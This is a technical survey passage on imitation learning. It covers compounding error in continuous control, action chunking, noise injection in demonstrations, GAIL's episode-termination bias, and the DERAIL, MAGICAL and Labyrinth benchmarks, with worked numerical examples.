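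Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that, in a simple case, more data doesn't lower the worst-case error rate. The expert's action depends on one number between 0 and 1, and changes no faster than that number does. After N exact samples, a learner can get within a distance of order 1/N of the expert's action on average. But in the worst case, its chance of matching the action exactly at a new point is zero for every N. The error rate e is then 1, and the bound H²e exceeds the largest possible loss on the task.

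Rounding actions to a grid makes exact matches possible again, but it introduces a small error at each step. Cao and Xie (2026) prove in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that the effect of this error grows only polynomially with the horizon if the system is stable and the policy meets a smoothness condition. Without such conditions, it can grow exponentially. A learner with continuous actions always makes small errors, so its performance depends on whether they shrink or grow.

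### A deviation that grows by a tenth per step

Suppose a cart should stay on a line. Let x be its distance from the line in millimetres and p the push it receives, with

next x = 1.1x + p.

The expert pushes by −1.1x, which returns the cart to the line in one step. Every demonstration starts on the line, so the recordings contain only x = 0 and p = 0.

A learner that never pushes fits these recordings perfectly. If its first push is off by 1 mm and it does nothing afterwards, the deviation grows by a factor of 1.1⁵⁰ over the next 50 steps, to 117 mm. After 100 steps, the cart is almost 14 metres from the line. If the learner adds a new error of 1 mm at every step, the deviation after 50 steps is 1,164 mm.

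No state here is a trap, since the expert could immediately bring the cart back from any distance. As on Loop, the learner fails to recover because it hasn't learned the correction, but the deviation here keeps growing, whereas each step in the wrong state on Loop carries the same penalty.

This cart is unstable even without control input, so small errors unsurprisingly grow. The construction by Simchowitz and colleagues is subtler, because deviations die out both without control input and under the expert's control.

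### What stability means

Take two runs of the same system, with states x and x′ and actions p and p′. The system is exponentially incrementally stable if there are constants G ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that, for any starting states and any actions,

distance at step t + 1 ≤ Gρ^t × (starting distance) + the sum over k ≤ t of Gρ^(t−k) × |p_k − p′_k|.

With G = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the effect of a single 10 mm error shrinks to 3.5 mm after ten more steps. The combined effect of a 10 mm error at every step never exceeds 100 mm.

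The definition applies in both open and closed loop. In open loop, the actions are fixed in advance and don't depend on the state. In closed loop, a policy reacts to the state at every step, and the formula compares runs with different disturbances added to the policy's actions. Simchowitz and colleagues require both open-loop stability and closed-loop stability with the expert. Closed-loop stability makes the recoverability u small, because the expert can always recover from one small error with little loss of performance.

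Neither condition covers the system in closed loop with the learner.

### Two systems that the recordings can't tell apart

The core of the construction is a pair of systems with two coordinates, x and y, and two pushes, p and q. With the constants from the proof, they are:

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next x | 1.25x + 0.375y + p | −0.9375x + 0.375y + p |
| Next y | −0.375x + 0.5y + q | 0.5y + q |
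| Expert's p | −1.25x − 0.375y | 0.9375x − 0.375y |
| Expert's q | 0.375x | 0 |

Each expert sends x to zero in one step and halves y. In this part of the task, every demonstration starts with x = 0, so x stays at zero and both experts choose p = −0.375y and q = 0. The recordings are identical, so the learner can't tell which system it is in.

Without control, a positive x in system 1 grows at first, but it also pushes y down, and the negative y then pulls x back. The expert's push of −0.375y cancels this pull, which is harmless for the expert because the expert also corrects x directly. The learner copies only the cancellation because the recordings don't include the correction.

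Let k be the learner's own response to x, so that p = kx − 0.375y. The table gives the factor by which each step multiplies x:

| Learner's response k | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1.25 (expert 1) | 0 | −2.19 |
| −0.156 (best compromise) | 1.09 | −1.09 |
| 0 (ignores x) | 1.25 | −0.94 |
| 0.9375 (expert 2) | 2.19 | 0 |

Every choice of k makes x grow in at least one of the two systems. Even the best compromise multiplies a deviation by 88 over 50 steps. A learner that never pushed would be stable in both systems, but it would not imitate the expert's response to y.

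The first deviation comes from the other half of the episodes, which start in a separate region along a third coordinate. There the expert's push is a curved function of the starting state, and the dynamics subtract the same function, so the expert lands on the origin. The learner can only approximate the function, so it lands with x slightly off. If the function has d inputs and s bounded derivatives, the learner's error after N demonstrations is of order N^(−s/d). Smooth transitions join the two regions, and the system remains stable.

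Simchowitz and colleagues prove that on at least one task in this family the learner's loss is at least of order

min(1.05^H × N^(−s/d), 1/(ML²)),

where L limits how steep the learner's policy is and M how sharply it curves. Its error on the expert's states can be as low as N^(−s/d). The factor 1.05^H is 11 for 50 steps and 132 for 100. The result covers every way of training on the recordings, including offline reinforcement learning with a known reward. It assumes that the learned policy is smooth, has no memory, and adds the same kind of random noise in every state, if it adds any. It also assumes that the learner doesn't know the dynamics, since otherwise it could consider only policies that keep the system stable.

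The data cover the expert's states well but not the states right beside them. The expert never has a nonzero x in the region around the origin, so a state 1 mm to the side is off-support and the coverage constant C is infinite. The missing mass is also uninformative here, because starting states come from a continuous range and never recur exactly. It is 1 at the first step for any number of demonstrations, even when a recorded state is very close. Coverage in continuous control has to include the directions in which the learner may drift.

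### Policies that avoid the growth

A variation on the cart shows why the theorem needs its restrictions. Let next x be either 1.1x + p or −1.1x + p, where the expert knows the sign and the learner doesn't. A smooth policy without memory responds near the line with some p = kx, and one of the two signs then makes x grow by at least 1.1 per step. Simchowitz and colleagues describe several ways around this:

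- The learner alternates between pushing by 1.1x and by −1.1x. One of the first two pushes is right, and x is then zero. A wrong first push only turns 1 mm into 2.2 mm.
- The learner remembers its last state and push, works out the sign from what happened, and corrects x.
- The learner chooses between the two pushes at random. Each step has a 50% chance of ending the problem and a 50% chance of multiplying x by 2.2. After ten steps, the deviation remains in about one run in 1,000, where it has grown to 2.7 metres.

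Such tricks don't always work. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, if the dynamics may be unstable, there is a loss of order 2^H times the learning error, up to a ceiling, for any policy that learns only from expert recordings, where H is the task length. The proof needs more state coordinates as H grows, about 37 for H = 50.

They also ran a four-dimensional version of the stable task, using only system 1 with slightly weaker growth. Each learner trained on 8,192 demonstrations, and the test runs lasted up to 32 steps. As an ordinary cloned network trained, its held-out error fell while its deviation in the test runs rose. Random pushes did worse than the learned policies at first but better by the end, because the system damps them. Diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random sample, did better than ordinary cloning, and committing to four or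 eight actions at a time improved them further.

A benchmark based on this proof should run each learner on both systems and report the worse result. If it used only system 2, a learner that ignores x would pass, because x shrinks by itself in that system.

### Committing to several actions at once

In action chunking, the policy predicts several actions from one observation and carries them out before observing again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that this prevents errors from growing exponentially if the dynamics are stable in open loop. The learner's reactions make deviations grow, but it doesn't react during a chunk, so the system damps them.

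As a rough illustration, suppose the learner's reaction to a new observation can multiply a deviation by five, and each step without a reaction shrinks it by an eighth. After 13 such steps, the deviation is smaller than it was before the reaction, since 5 × 0.875¹³ is 0.88. If the reaction could multiply the deviation by 50, the chunk would need 30 steps. The necessary chunk length grows only with the logarithm of this multiplier.

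With long enough action chunks, the total squared deviation from the expert's run is at most a constant times the squared error on the expert's data, whatever the horizon. The theorem also requires that the chunks come from a policy that stabilises some model of the dynamics, though this model may be wrong. The learner must carry out the whole chunk, because predicting many actions and using only the first leaves it reacting at every step.

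Zhang and colleagues tested this on a six-dimensional version of system 1 with 100 demonstrations. Policies with chunks of 1 to 16 actions all had a training error of at most one in a million. Deviations still grew rapidly when the policy reacted often. Chunking reduced the growth, even though training did not enforce the condition about a stabilised model.

On a simulated tool-hanging task, executing longer chunks of actions raised success much more than predicting longer chunks did. Success fell again when the chunks became very long, and the longest made the robot act without feedback for about 1.5 seconds. The expert was deterministic and the learner saw the full state, so neither hidden information nor varied human behaviour can explain the gain. In this task the policy commands positions and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them, which makes the system roughly stable in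 open loop. Chunking severely reduced performance on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a controller.

Later work has cast doubt on whether stability is the main reason chunking helps on robots. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, studied 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. A policy that chose one action at a time, but from an observation several steps old, did at least as well as chunking. People react with a delay, and the observation from ten steps earlier predicted their actions best. They agree that chunking reduces compounding error, but found that using old observations often reduces it enough. They also argue that a chunking policy is more robust because it behaves like a group of policies with different delays. A policy run with random delays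 matched chunking in every setting they tried.

In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) measured the open-loop condition directly on twelve simulated manipulation tasks. Goyal added a small error to one action, replayed the remaining actions unchanged, and fitted an exponential rate to the deviation. For most states the rate was too small or too uncertain to classify. Among the rest, growth was more common than shrinkage. In demonstrations of two tasks, the median rates were 0.009 and 0.017 per step, which correspond to growth of 24% and 50% over the 24 steps measured. Much of the growth came early, so these rates shouldn't be extrapolated to longer runs. Letting the policy react after the error rarely produced clear shrinkage either. The tasks included tool hanging, where chunking had helped, so the benefit of chunking there probably doesn't depend on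 stability alone.

### Adding noise while the expert demonstrates

If the dynamics are unstable in open loop, the demonstrations have to be recorded differently. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions during execution but record the actions the expert intended. If noise moved x to 0.1, the expert would then push by −0.125 in system 1 and by +0.094 in system 2. A single noisy demonstration therefore shows the learner the correction, which clean demonstrations never contain.

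This remedy requires the expert to keep the system stable and the dynamics and policies to be smooth, but it doesn't require open-loop stability. The size of the noise, σ, must also stay below a limit set by the smoothness. Under these conditions, the total squared deviation is at most of order H/σ² times the squared error on the training data.

The noise doesn't have to explore every direction. Both the noise and the learner's errors enter the system through actions, so the noise explores most in the directions where errors spread most. Simchowitz and colleagues had proved a similar guarantee for cloning without added noise, but only when the expert's states already spread out in all directions.

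Some demonstrations should be recorded without added noise. Suppose the expert returns to the origin at every step, and noise of fixed size moves it away each time. The recordings then show how the expert acts at that distance but never at the origin. Without at least one noise-free demonstration to reveal the mistake, a policy could fit the recordings perfectly and still be wrong at the origin, where it will spend most of its time.

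On HalfCheetah, cloning with enough noise added to the expert's actions did about as well as DAgger and DART, a method that adapts the noise to the learner's errors over several rounds. Cloning with noise collects all its data at once, without observing the learner's behaviour. Larger noise worked better within the range tested, but recording the noisy action instead of the intended one performed very badly at the highest noise level. The share of clean demonstrations mattered little once there were enough noisy ones. On Humanoid, a simulated walking robot, noise gave reliable results, while DAgger and DART could do worse. The experimenters limited the noise on Humanoid because too much would make the expert fall over.

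### When training noise changes the result

Two years before these proofs, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, found a puzzling instability in cloned policies for the two-legged robot Walker2d. They made the problem as easy as they could, with 1,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps, a deterministic expert, and a network able to represent it. The cloning loss fell smoothly during training, but the reward fluctuated sharply, even between consecutive network updates.

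Networks usually train on small random batches of data, so each update contains some noise. Block and colleagues moved a trained network's weights slightly along two directions of this noise. The loss changed smoothly, while the reward jumped erratically. A deviation that grows 1% per step is 21,000 times larger after 1,000 steps, while one that shrinks 1% per step almost vanishes. A tiny change in the policy can therefore determine whether the robot stays upright.

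They tried 278 changes to the training setup. Larger networks and standard regularisation didn't remove the swings, and neither did an endless supply of fresh demonstrations. Larger batches and a rapidly falling learning rate did reduce them but made training slower. The most effective remedy was to keep a running average of the weights,

new average = (1 − γ) × old average + γ × new weights,

and to use the averaged network as the policy. This greatly reduced the swings and never lowered performance in their tests. Small language models showed a similar instability, with neighbouring updates producing different continuations of the same story.

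Simchowitz and colleagues see their theorem as support for this work, because in both cases the trouble comes from feedback between the system and an imperfect policy. Averaging reduces the noise from training, but the theorem also implies a limit: if the averaged policy is still smooth and without memory, it can't supply a correction that the recordings lack. Changing the data may help more. In a small informal trial, Block and colleagues found that collecting data with DART also reduced the swings considerably.

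### Compared with an absorbing bad state

A task with an absorbing bad state measures how often a learner makes a fatal choice. It doesn't measure the size of errors, so it can't detect a policy that is nearly right everywhere but amplifies its own small errors. The continuous task is designed to detect such policies, but its expert can recover from any small deviation, so the task can't test whether a learner avoids irreversible mistakes.

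Remedies also rank differently on the two kinds of task. On Rajaraman and colleagues' quiz-like task, chunking would mean choosing several actions before seeing the states they apply to. Noise would also do harm there. If it spoiled one expert action in 100, only 37% of demonstrations would last 100 steps without entering the bad state, and the rest would end with useless recordings of it. On Loop, the same noise would give the learner examples of the expert recovering from errors.

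The growth rates differ as well. When the horizon doubles from 50 to 100 steps, a learner on the walkway needs an error rate about four times lower to keep the same loss. A learner on the unstable cart needs a first error 117 times smaller to end at the same distance from the line.

An experimenter who records only reward can easily miss this difference. Suppose the cart loses one point per step once it is a metre from the line. A deviation of 1 mm reaches that distance after 73 steps, and the loss then grows by one point per step, just as it does in the ditch. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore measured the deviation itself, in the direction where it grows. On a plot with a logarithmic vertical axis and a linear horizontal axis, exponential growth is a straight line until it reaches its limit.

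Walking robots combine both problems, since small errors can grow and a fall can end the episode. The errors don't have to grow exponentially, as Foster and colleagues found with Walker2d. A policy could earn a low reward because it enlarged a small deviation, or because the expert walks so close to falling that a slight error causes a fall. Block and colleagues model the second case with a reward that drops suddenly once a policy parameter is too far from its best value. Goyal's method of adding a small error and tracking the deviation could help distinguish these cases, if the experimenter follows the robot only until it falls.

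## Diagnostic suites and mazes

A low reward can have several causes, so some researchers have published suites of small tasks, each meant to test one ability or one kind of change. Examples include DERAIL, MAGICAL and Labyrinth.

Some tests change the task itself between training and testing. If someone moves the walls of a maze that a robot has learned to cross, the robot faces a new task. If the robot takes a wrong turn in the original maze and enters a corridor that the demonstrations don't include, it is in an unvisited state of the same task. A practical way to tell these situations apart is to ask whether the learner could have reached the situation through its own actions, starting where the demonstrations start. The maze with moved walls is a new task because the robot's actions can't move walls.

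The remedies differ too. Practice in the original maze, or an expert's answers there, can cover every corridor but may teach the robot nothing about another maze. The distinction depends on what counts as the state. If the state includes the walls, all mazes are start states of one large task, and demonstrations from enough mazes would cover it.

### DERAIL and its design criteria

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) compares its tasks to unit tests, which each check one small part of a program. Each task should isolate one property, so that a failure points to its cause, and be as simple as possible, so that experimenters can repeat it many times. Together, the tasks should cover a broad range of abilities.

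They tested behavioural cloning, three implementations of GAIL and two of AIRL, a related adversarial method. They also tested two older methods that infer a reward function from demonstrations (MaxEnt IRL and MCE IRL), and DRLHP, which learns a reward function from comparisons between pairs of behaviours. Each method ran with 15 random seeds for 500,000 steps, mostly with default settings. A score of 0 matches random actions, and 1 matches the expert.

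| Task | What the agent must do | Property tested | Notable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiskyPath | Take a safe route instead of a shortcut that fails half the time | Handling chance | MaxEnt IRL did poorly, MCE IRL did well |
| EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm− | Prolong the episode or end it | Bias about endings | Each GAIL implementation failed on one of the pair |
| NoisyObs | Reach the centre of a grid despite 20 random inputs | Ignoring noise | Cloning was near-optimal |
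| Branching | Make ten correct choices in a row | Exploration | Methods with demonstrations mostly succeeded, DRLHP often didn't |
| Parabola | Follow a curve | Continuous actions | Most methods succeeded, cloning was near random |
| LargestSum | Choose the half of a list of 50 numbers with the larger sum | Many inputs | Cloning matched the expert, most others didn't |
| InitShift | Start where the expert never went | Changed start | Every method that used demonstrations failed |
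| ProcGoal | Reach a goal on a large grid | New positions | Cloning matched the expert |
| Sort | Sort four numbers by swapping them | Learning a procedure | Cloning was near random |

Each wrong choice in Branching leads to a dead end, which traps the agent like the ditch on the walkway. This makes exploration hard, and an agent that chooses at random reaches the goal on average once in 1,024 episodes. Imitation is easy, though, because the right action has the same label everywhere, as on Reset Cliff.

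#### Unvisited states in DERAIL

InitShift directly tests the learner in a state the expert never visited. The agent moves left or right down a small tree. The expert starts at the top and goes right twice, to a leaf worth 2 points. The learner starts one level down on the left, where going left earns 1 point and going right loses 1. The learner could have reached this state from the top by going left, so the task is the same.

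The demonstrations contain only moves to the right. Methods that learned a reward for each combination of state and action did worse than random, because they had learned to favour going right. Methods that learned a reward for states alone scored close to random. Only DRLHP succeeded, since it received comparisons between the learner's own attempts. The other methods lacked the necessary information, because the demonstrations would look the same if the rewards of the two left-hand leaves were swapped. InitShift doesn't show whether a learner would enter the left branch through its own mistakes, because the designer puts the learner there.

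On ProcGoal, by contrast, cloning matched the expert even though the demonstrations missed most starting states, probably because the right move depends only on the direction of the goal. There are about 808,000 combinations of start and goal positions. With 500,000 recorded steps and 30 steps per episode, the demonstrations could cover at most about 2% of them, so the missing mass at the start was at least 98%.

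Parabola may be harder for cloning because the expert always stays exactly on the curve. A learner can fit the recordings by copying the curve's slope and ignoring its own height. An early error then persists until the end of the episode, as it does on the continuous tasks where the recordings contain no corrections. Freire and colleagues' more general explanation is that reward-learning methods handle new states better because they favour goal-directed behaviour.

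### How episode endings leak the reward

The two EarlyTerm tasks have the same three states. The agent moves from the first state to the second, where it can go back or end the episode by entering the third. If it keeps going back, the episode ends after ten steps. The agent earns 1 point per step in EarlyTerm+ and loses 1 point per step in EarlyTerm−, so the expert lasts ten steps in EarlyTerm+ and two in EarlyTerm−.

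The scores of three simple policies follow from these rules:

| Policy | Average length | EarlyTerm+ score | EarlyTerm− score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stays | 10 steps | 1.0 | −3.3 |
| Ends as soon as possible | 2 steps | −0.3 | 1.0 |
| Random | 3.9 steps | 0 | 0 |

A learner that always prefers long episodes looks perfect on EarlyTerm+, even if it has learned nothing from the expert, so detecting this bias requires both tasks. Two of the three GAIL implementations, from the Stable Baselines and `imitation` libraries, matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third, written by Justin Fu, showed the opposite pattern.

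#### Where the bias comes from

GAIL's discriminator outputs D, its estimate of the probability that a state and action came from the expert. Implementations use different formulas to compute the learner's reward from D. The reward −log(1 − D) is always positive, and log D is always negative. The learner receives no further reward after an episode ends, so the first formula encourages it to prolong the episode and the second encourages it to end the episode, regardless of what the expert did.

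Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, illustrate this with a task in which the expert goes from s1 to s2 and then to a goal, where the episode ends. A learner instead goes from s1 to s2, back to s1, to s2 again and then to the goal. Suppose the discriminator has learned to tell these two routes apart as well as possible. With the positive formula and natural logarithms, the rewards are:

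- 0.69 for going from s1 to s2, which makes up half the steps on both routes
- 1.10 for going from s2 to the goal, which makes up a larger share of the expert's steps
- 0 for going back, which the expert never does.

With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the direct route earns 1.78 and the loop earns 2.44, so the learner chooses the loop even though the discriminator has correctly identified the backward step. Even if the learner copied the expert perfectly, making D 0.5 on both of the expert's steps, the loop would earn at least 2.05 and the direct route 1.38.

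AIRL's reward, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative, but it is mostly negative early in training because the discriminator easily recognises the untrained learner. The learner may therefore end episodes early to avoid further negative rewards.

This bias can produce good results for the wrong reason. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a policy on Hopper, a one-legged robot, with an untrained discriminator that always output 0.5. The policy used no demonstrations and earned a constant reward for staying up. It still reached about 1,000 points, roughly a third of the expert's score, and beat behavioural cloning. On tasks where a robot arm had to finish quickly, the same positive reward formula failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

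#### Adding an absorbing state

Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to continue the episode in an explicit absorbing state and learn a reward for it. If r_a is that reward and γ is the discount factor, the return from the last ordinary step is

r(last step) + γr_a + γ²r_a + … = r(last step) + γr_a/(1 − γ).

Before training, when D is 0.5 everywhere, the agent receives a reward of 0.69 at each step, both before and after the episode ends. With γ = 0.99, every episode has a discounted return of 69.3, however early the agent enters the absorbing state, so the preference for long or short episodes disappears.

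The discriminator can learn from the absorbing state whether ending an episode is desirable. If the expert's episodes end at a goal, the recordings include the absorbing state, which raises that state's reward. If only the learner's episodes end, because it falls, the discriminator associates the absorbing state with the learner and lowers the reward. The implementation marks the absorbing state with an extra input that is 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. The learner estimates the state's value through ordinary updates because using the formula directly was much less stable.

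Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues tested this remedy in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), a study of more than 500,000 trained agents. Without an absorbing state, the positive formula did much better than the others on five tasks where better behaviour produces longer episodes. Its advantage disappeared once they added an absorbing state. Some differences between published methods may therefore reflect how the code handles the end of an episode.

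The remedy makes the programming harder. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out that it turns a finite task into an infinite one and requires extra code around the environment.

#### Why fixed length is safer

An absorbing state removes the bias, but a learner can still infer what counts as success or failure from when the designer chose to end the episode. According to the documentation of the imitation library, a learner can solve CartPole or MountainCar by learning only the sign of the reward. Absorbing states let all algorithms exploit this information equally well, so a high score is still weak evidence of successful imitation.

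The documentation recommends fixed-length episodes. By default, the library blocks training with GAIL, AIRL or DRLHP on tasks with variable-length episodes. It doesn't apply this check to behavioural cloning or DAgger, which learn from individual decisions and can't exploit episode length.

The seals library, which maintains the DERAIL tasks, includes versions of common robot tasks without informative endings. For other environments, seals' *Utilities* documents a wrapper that replaces the ending with an absorbing state. The wrapper repeats the last observation in that state unless the user supplies a separate one. Supplying a distinct observation is better because a discriminator might otherwise confuse the absorbing state with an ordinary moment in the episode.

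This matters for any benchmark with a terminal bad state. On the walkway, a fallen robot stays in the ditch until step H, so falling doesn't shorten the episode. If the episode ended at the fall instead, scores would depend partly on the sign of the learner's reward. A learner whose reward is always positive would avoid the ditch without learning anything from the expert, and one whose reward is always negative would jump in to end the episode.

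### MAGICAL

In *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (2020), Toyer, Shah and colleagues test whether a learner can achieve the expert's goal in a changed setting. A simulated robot with a gripper drives around a small square workspace, which the learner sees as an image. The eight tasks include pushing a block to the opposite corner, driving into a coloured region, arranging blocks in a line and sorting them by colour or shape.

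All demonstrations of a task start from one arrangement. The tests then make separate changes:

- Jitter moves the robot and objects by up to 5% of the possible range.
- Layout places them at random.
- Colour and Shape change the blocks' appearance, and Colour can also change the goal region's.
- CountPlus changes the number of blocks, along with their colours, shapes and positions.
- Dynamics slightly changes friction and motor strength.

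A final test combines all the changes that apply to the task. Each task has a fixed length, between 40 and 320 steps, so that the time at which an episode ends doesn't reveal the goal. A robot that does nothing scores 0, and a perfect result scores 1.

#### Which changes broke which learners

Toyer and colleagues trained image networks from scratch on ten human demonstrations per task, with five random seeds. The results therefore describe the methods of 2020, before large pretrained robot models. Averaged over the tasks to which each change applies, the scores were:

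| Test | Behavioural cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated setting | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Dynamics | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Jitter | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Shape | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Colour | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Layout | 0.14 | 0.22 |

The Layout variant reduced performance the most. On a task where the robot had to find the one block that didn't match its region, the learned policy drove through a similar arc wherever the robot started. Training on slightly shifted and rotated images helped behavioural cloning on the Jitter variant but hardly helped on Layout.

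Changing colours hurt GAIL more than it hurt behavioural cloning. On the task of finding a duplicate of a given block, GAIL's score dropped from 0.98 to 0.23 under new colours but only to 0.95 under new shapes. Training one network on all eight tasks sometimes made transfer to new colours worse. Toyer and colleagues suggest that the network may have used colour to tell the tasks apart.

The camera view also affected which changes a learner could handle. On the task of driving into a region, GAIL scored 1.00 in the demonstrated setting with either view:

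| GAIL's camera view | New colour | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on the robot | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Fixed on the workspace | 0.95 | 0.08 |

With the centred view, the robot tended to turn until the region was straight ahead and then drive forward, which works wherever the region is. Averaging over all changes would hide this trade-off.

The averages also include tasks that the learners couldn't do even without a change. On sorting by colour, cloning scored 0.16 and GAIL 0.12 in the demonstrated setting, so their failure in other settings is weak evidence about generalisation. Cloned policies tended to freeze, and removing the demonstrator's pauses helped, as it did in Cowling's robot experiment.

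#### What MAGICAL measures

Most of MAGICAL's changes create new tasks, because the robot can't repaint a block, add one or change the friction. Toyer and colleagues acknowledge that all settings can also be read as belonging to one distribution, with the demonstrations as a single sample from it.

Jitter comes closest to testing unvisited states of the same task, since small driving errors can put the robot or a block slightly out of place. Under Layout, the robot could in principle push blocks into almost any arrangement, but it can't move a goal region. On the line-making task, where the layout involves only the robot and blocks, the change lowered cloning's score from 0.48 to 0.20 and GAIL's from 0.33 to 0.20. Even there, a random arrangement is unlike one that a few mistakes would produce. MAGICAL is therefore a weak test of compounding error, and it has no deliberate trap.

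Toyer and colleagues chose MAGICAL's demonstrations so that, unlike in InitShift, a person could work out the goal from them well enough to solve the changed versions. A failure therefore reflects the learner's assumptions about the world as well as what the data contain.

### Labyrinth

In *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025) argue that common benchmarks barely test generalisation. On MountainCar, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, they recorded one successful sequence of actions with a reward of −106.45. They replayed it in 100 new episodes without looking at the car's state and averaged −104.87, which counts as solving the task. On Hopper, they copied the action from the recorded state nearest to the current one and earned 3,530 points, against the expert's 3,536.

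Labyrinth is a maze environment on a square grid. The agent sees an image of the whole maze and moves up, down, left or right. If it walks into a wall, it stays in place but uses up a step. The software checks that no maze appears twice within a set or across the training, validation and test sets. By default, the agent starts in the bottom left corner and the goal is in the top right.

#### Rewards and optimal actions

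For a maze of width w and height h, each step that doesn't reach the goal earns

−0.1/(wh),

and reaching the goal earns

1 + L × 0.1/(wh),

where L is the length of the shortest route. The extra term cancels the step penalties on that route, so the shortest solution earns a total of 1 in every maze. In a 5 × 5 maze, each step loses 0.004 points. An agent that takes 20 steps where 8 would do therefore earns about 0.95. The reward is only for evaluation, since the imitation learners don't receive it.

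The software stores the maze as a graph, with tiles as nodes and openings between them as edges. Gavenski and Rodrigues report using Johnson's algorithm to find all paths from start to goal. The standard algorithm calculates the shortest distance between every pair of nodes, so listing every path takes another search. The distances are enough to find an optimal action on any tile, which is to move to a neighbour one step closer to the goal.

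#### Baseline results

They tested six methods with a small image network. Besides cloning, DAgger and GAIL, these were:

- BCO, which infers the expert's actions from recordings of states alone
- IUPE, which also does this but adds exploration
- SQIL, which uses reinforcement learning with a reward for matching the expert's data.

Methods that practised could do so only in the training mazes. The table gives the share of 5 × 5 mazes each method solved:

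| Method | Training mazes | Same walls, new start | Same walls, new start and goal | Test mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 37% | 40% | 0% | 2% |
| DAgger | 57% | 62% | 0% | 4% |
| GAIL | 61% | 68% | 0% | 3% |
| BCO | 70% | 73% | 0% | 3% |
| SQIL | 4% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| IUPE | 75% | 80% | 0% | 5% |

Starting the agent on a new tile is a test within the same task, because the agent could walk to that tile. This didn't lower any method's success rate, but some of these tiles may lie on the recorded route or close to the goal, which would make the test easier. New walls create a new task, and nearly everything failed on it. DAgger solved 20 percentage points more of the training mazes than behavioural cloning did, but only 2 points more of the test mazes, as expected if the expert answers queries only in the training mazes.

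The learners may have scored zero on new goals because the demonstrations were ambiguous, as on InitShift, rather than because they could not navigate. The goal is in the top right corner in every demonstration, so "go to the top right" and "go to the goal tile" fit the recordings equally well.

#### Too little training and too few routes

Cloning's 2% success rate on the test mazes also overstates how hard they are, since cloning had solved only 37% of the mazes it trained on. When Gavenski and Rodrigues trained it for 10,000 passes through the data instead of 1,000, it solved every training maze and 34% of the test mazes. With ResNet-18, a larger image network, it solved 53% of the test mazes.

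They interpret this as better recognition of images rather than an ability to navigate. The success rate can't distinguish between these explanations, because a simple rule, such as moving up or right wherever no wall blocks the way, might solve many mazes when the start and goal are always in the same corners. Testing that rule as a baseline would show how much of the 53% requires planning.

Smaller mazes are even less suitable for testing generalisation. A 3 × 3 maze has 6 possible routes that use only up and right moves, a 4 × 4 maze has 20 and a 5 × 5 maze has 70. With 100 training mazes of size 4 × 4, many test mazes will share a route with a training maze. Cloning solved 34% of the 4 × 4 training mazes and 37% of the test mazes, so it did poorly on both and no worse on new mazes.

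Labyrinth could separate failures in unvisited states from failures on new tasks better than the published results do. An optimal action is available for every tile, so an experimenter could place the agent on each tile and check its choice. In a 5 × 5 maze, the shortest possible route covers 9 tiles and leaves 16 others. Errors on those 16 tiles of a training maze would show how the agent handles unvisited states, and errors in a test maze would show how it handles a new task. Gavenski and Rodrigues describe this kind of check, but their tables report only success rates and average rewards.

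#### Ice floors

Labyrinth also has a version with ice, which ends the episode in failure if the agent steps on it. The software creates a maze with at least two routes to the goal, chooses one, and turns the tiles that belong only to that route into ice. If the ice stays in place between training and testing, it is an off-support bad state like the ditch. An experimenter can also move the ice to another route for the test, which makes the test a new task.

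The published baselines don't include ice floors, and anyone who uses ice floors will have to deal with termination bias, because both the ice and the goal end the episode. Without an explicit absorbing state, an always-positive reward encourages the learner to avoid both, and an always-negative reward encourages it to reach whichever is closer. The absorbing states for the goal and the ice also need different observations, or the discriminator can't distinguish success from failure.

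The evaluation reward has a similar problem, because the published formula contains no penalty for falling through ice. An agent that falls through on its third step loses about 0.012 points. In the navigation results, a failed episode loses about 4 points, which is the penalty for 1,000 steps in a 5 × 5 maze. An agent that falls through the ice early would therefore score higher than one that avoids the ice but never finds the goal. Evaluations on ice floors should report falls, time-outs and successes separately.
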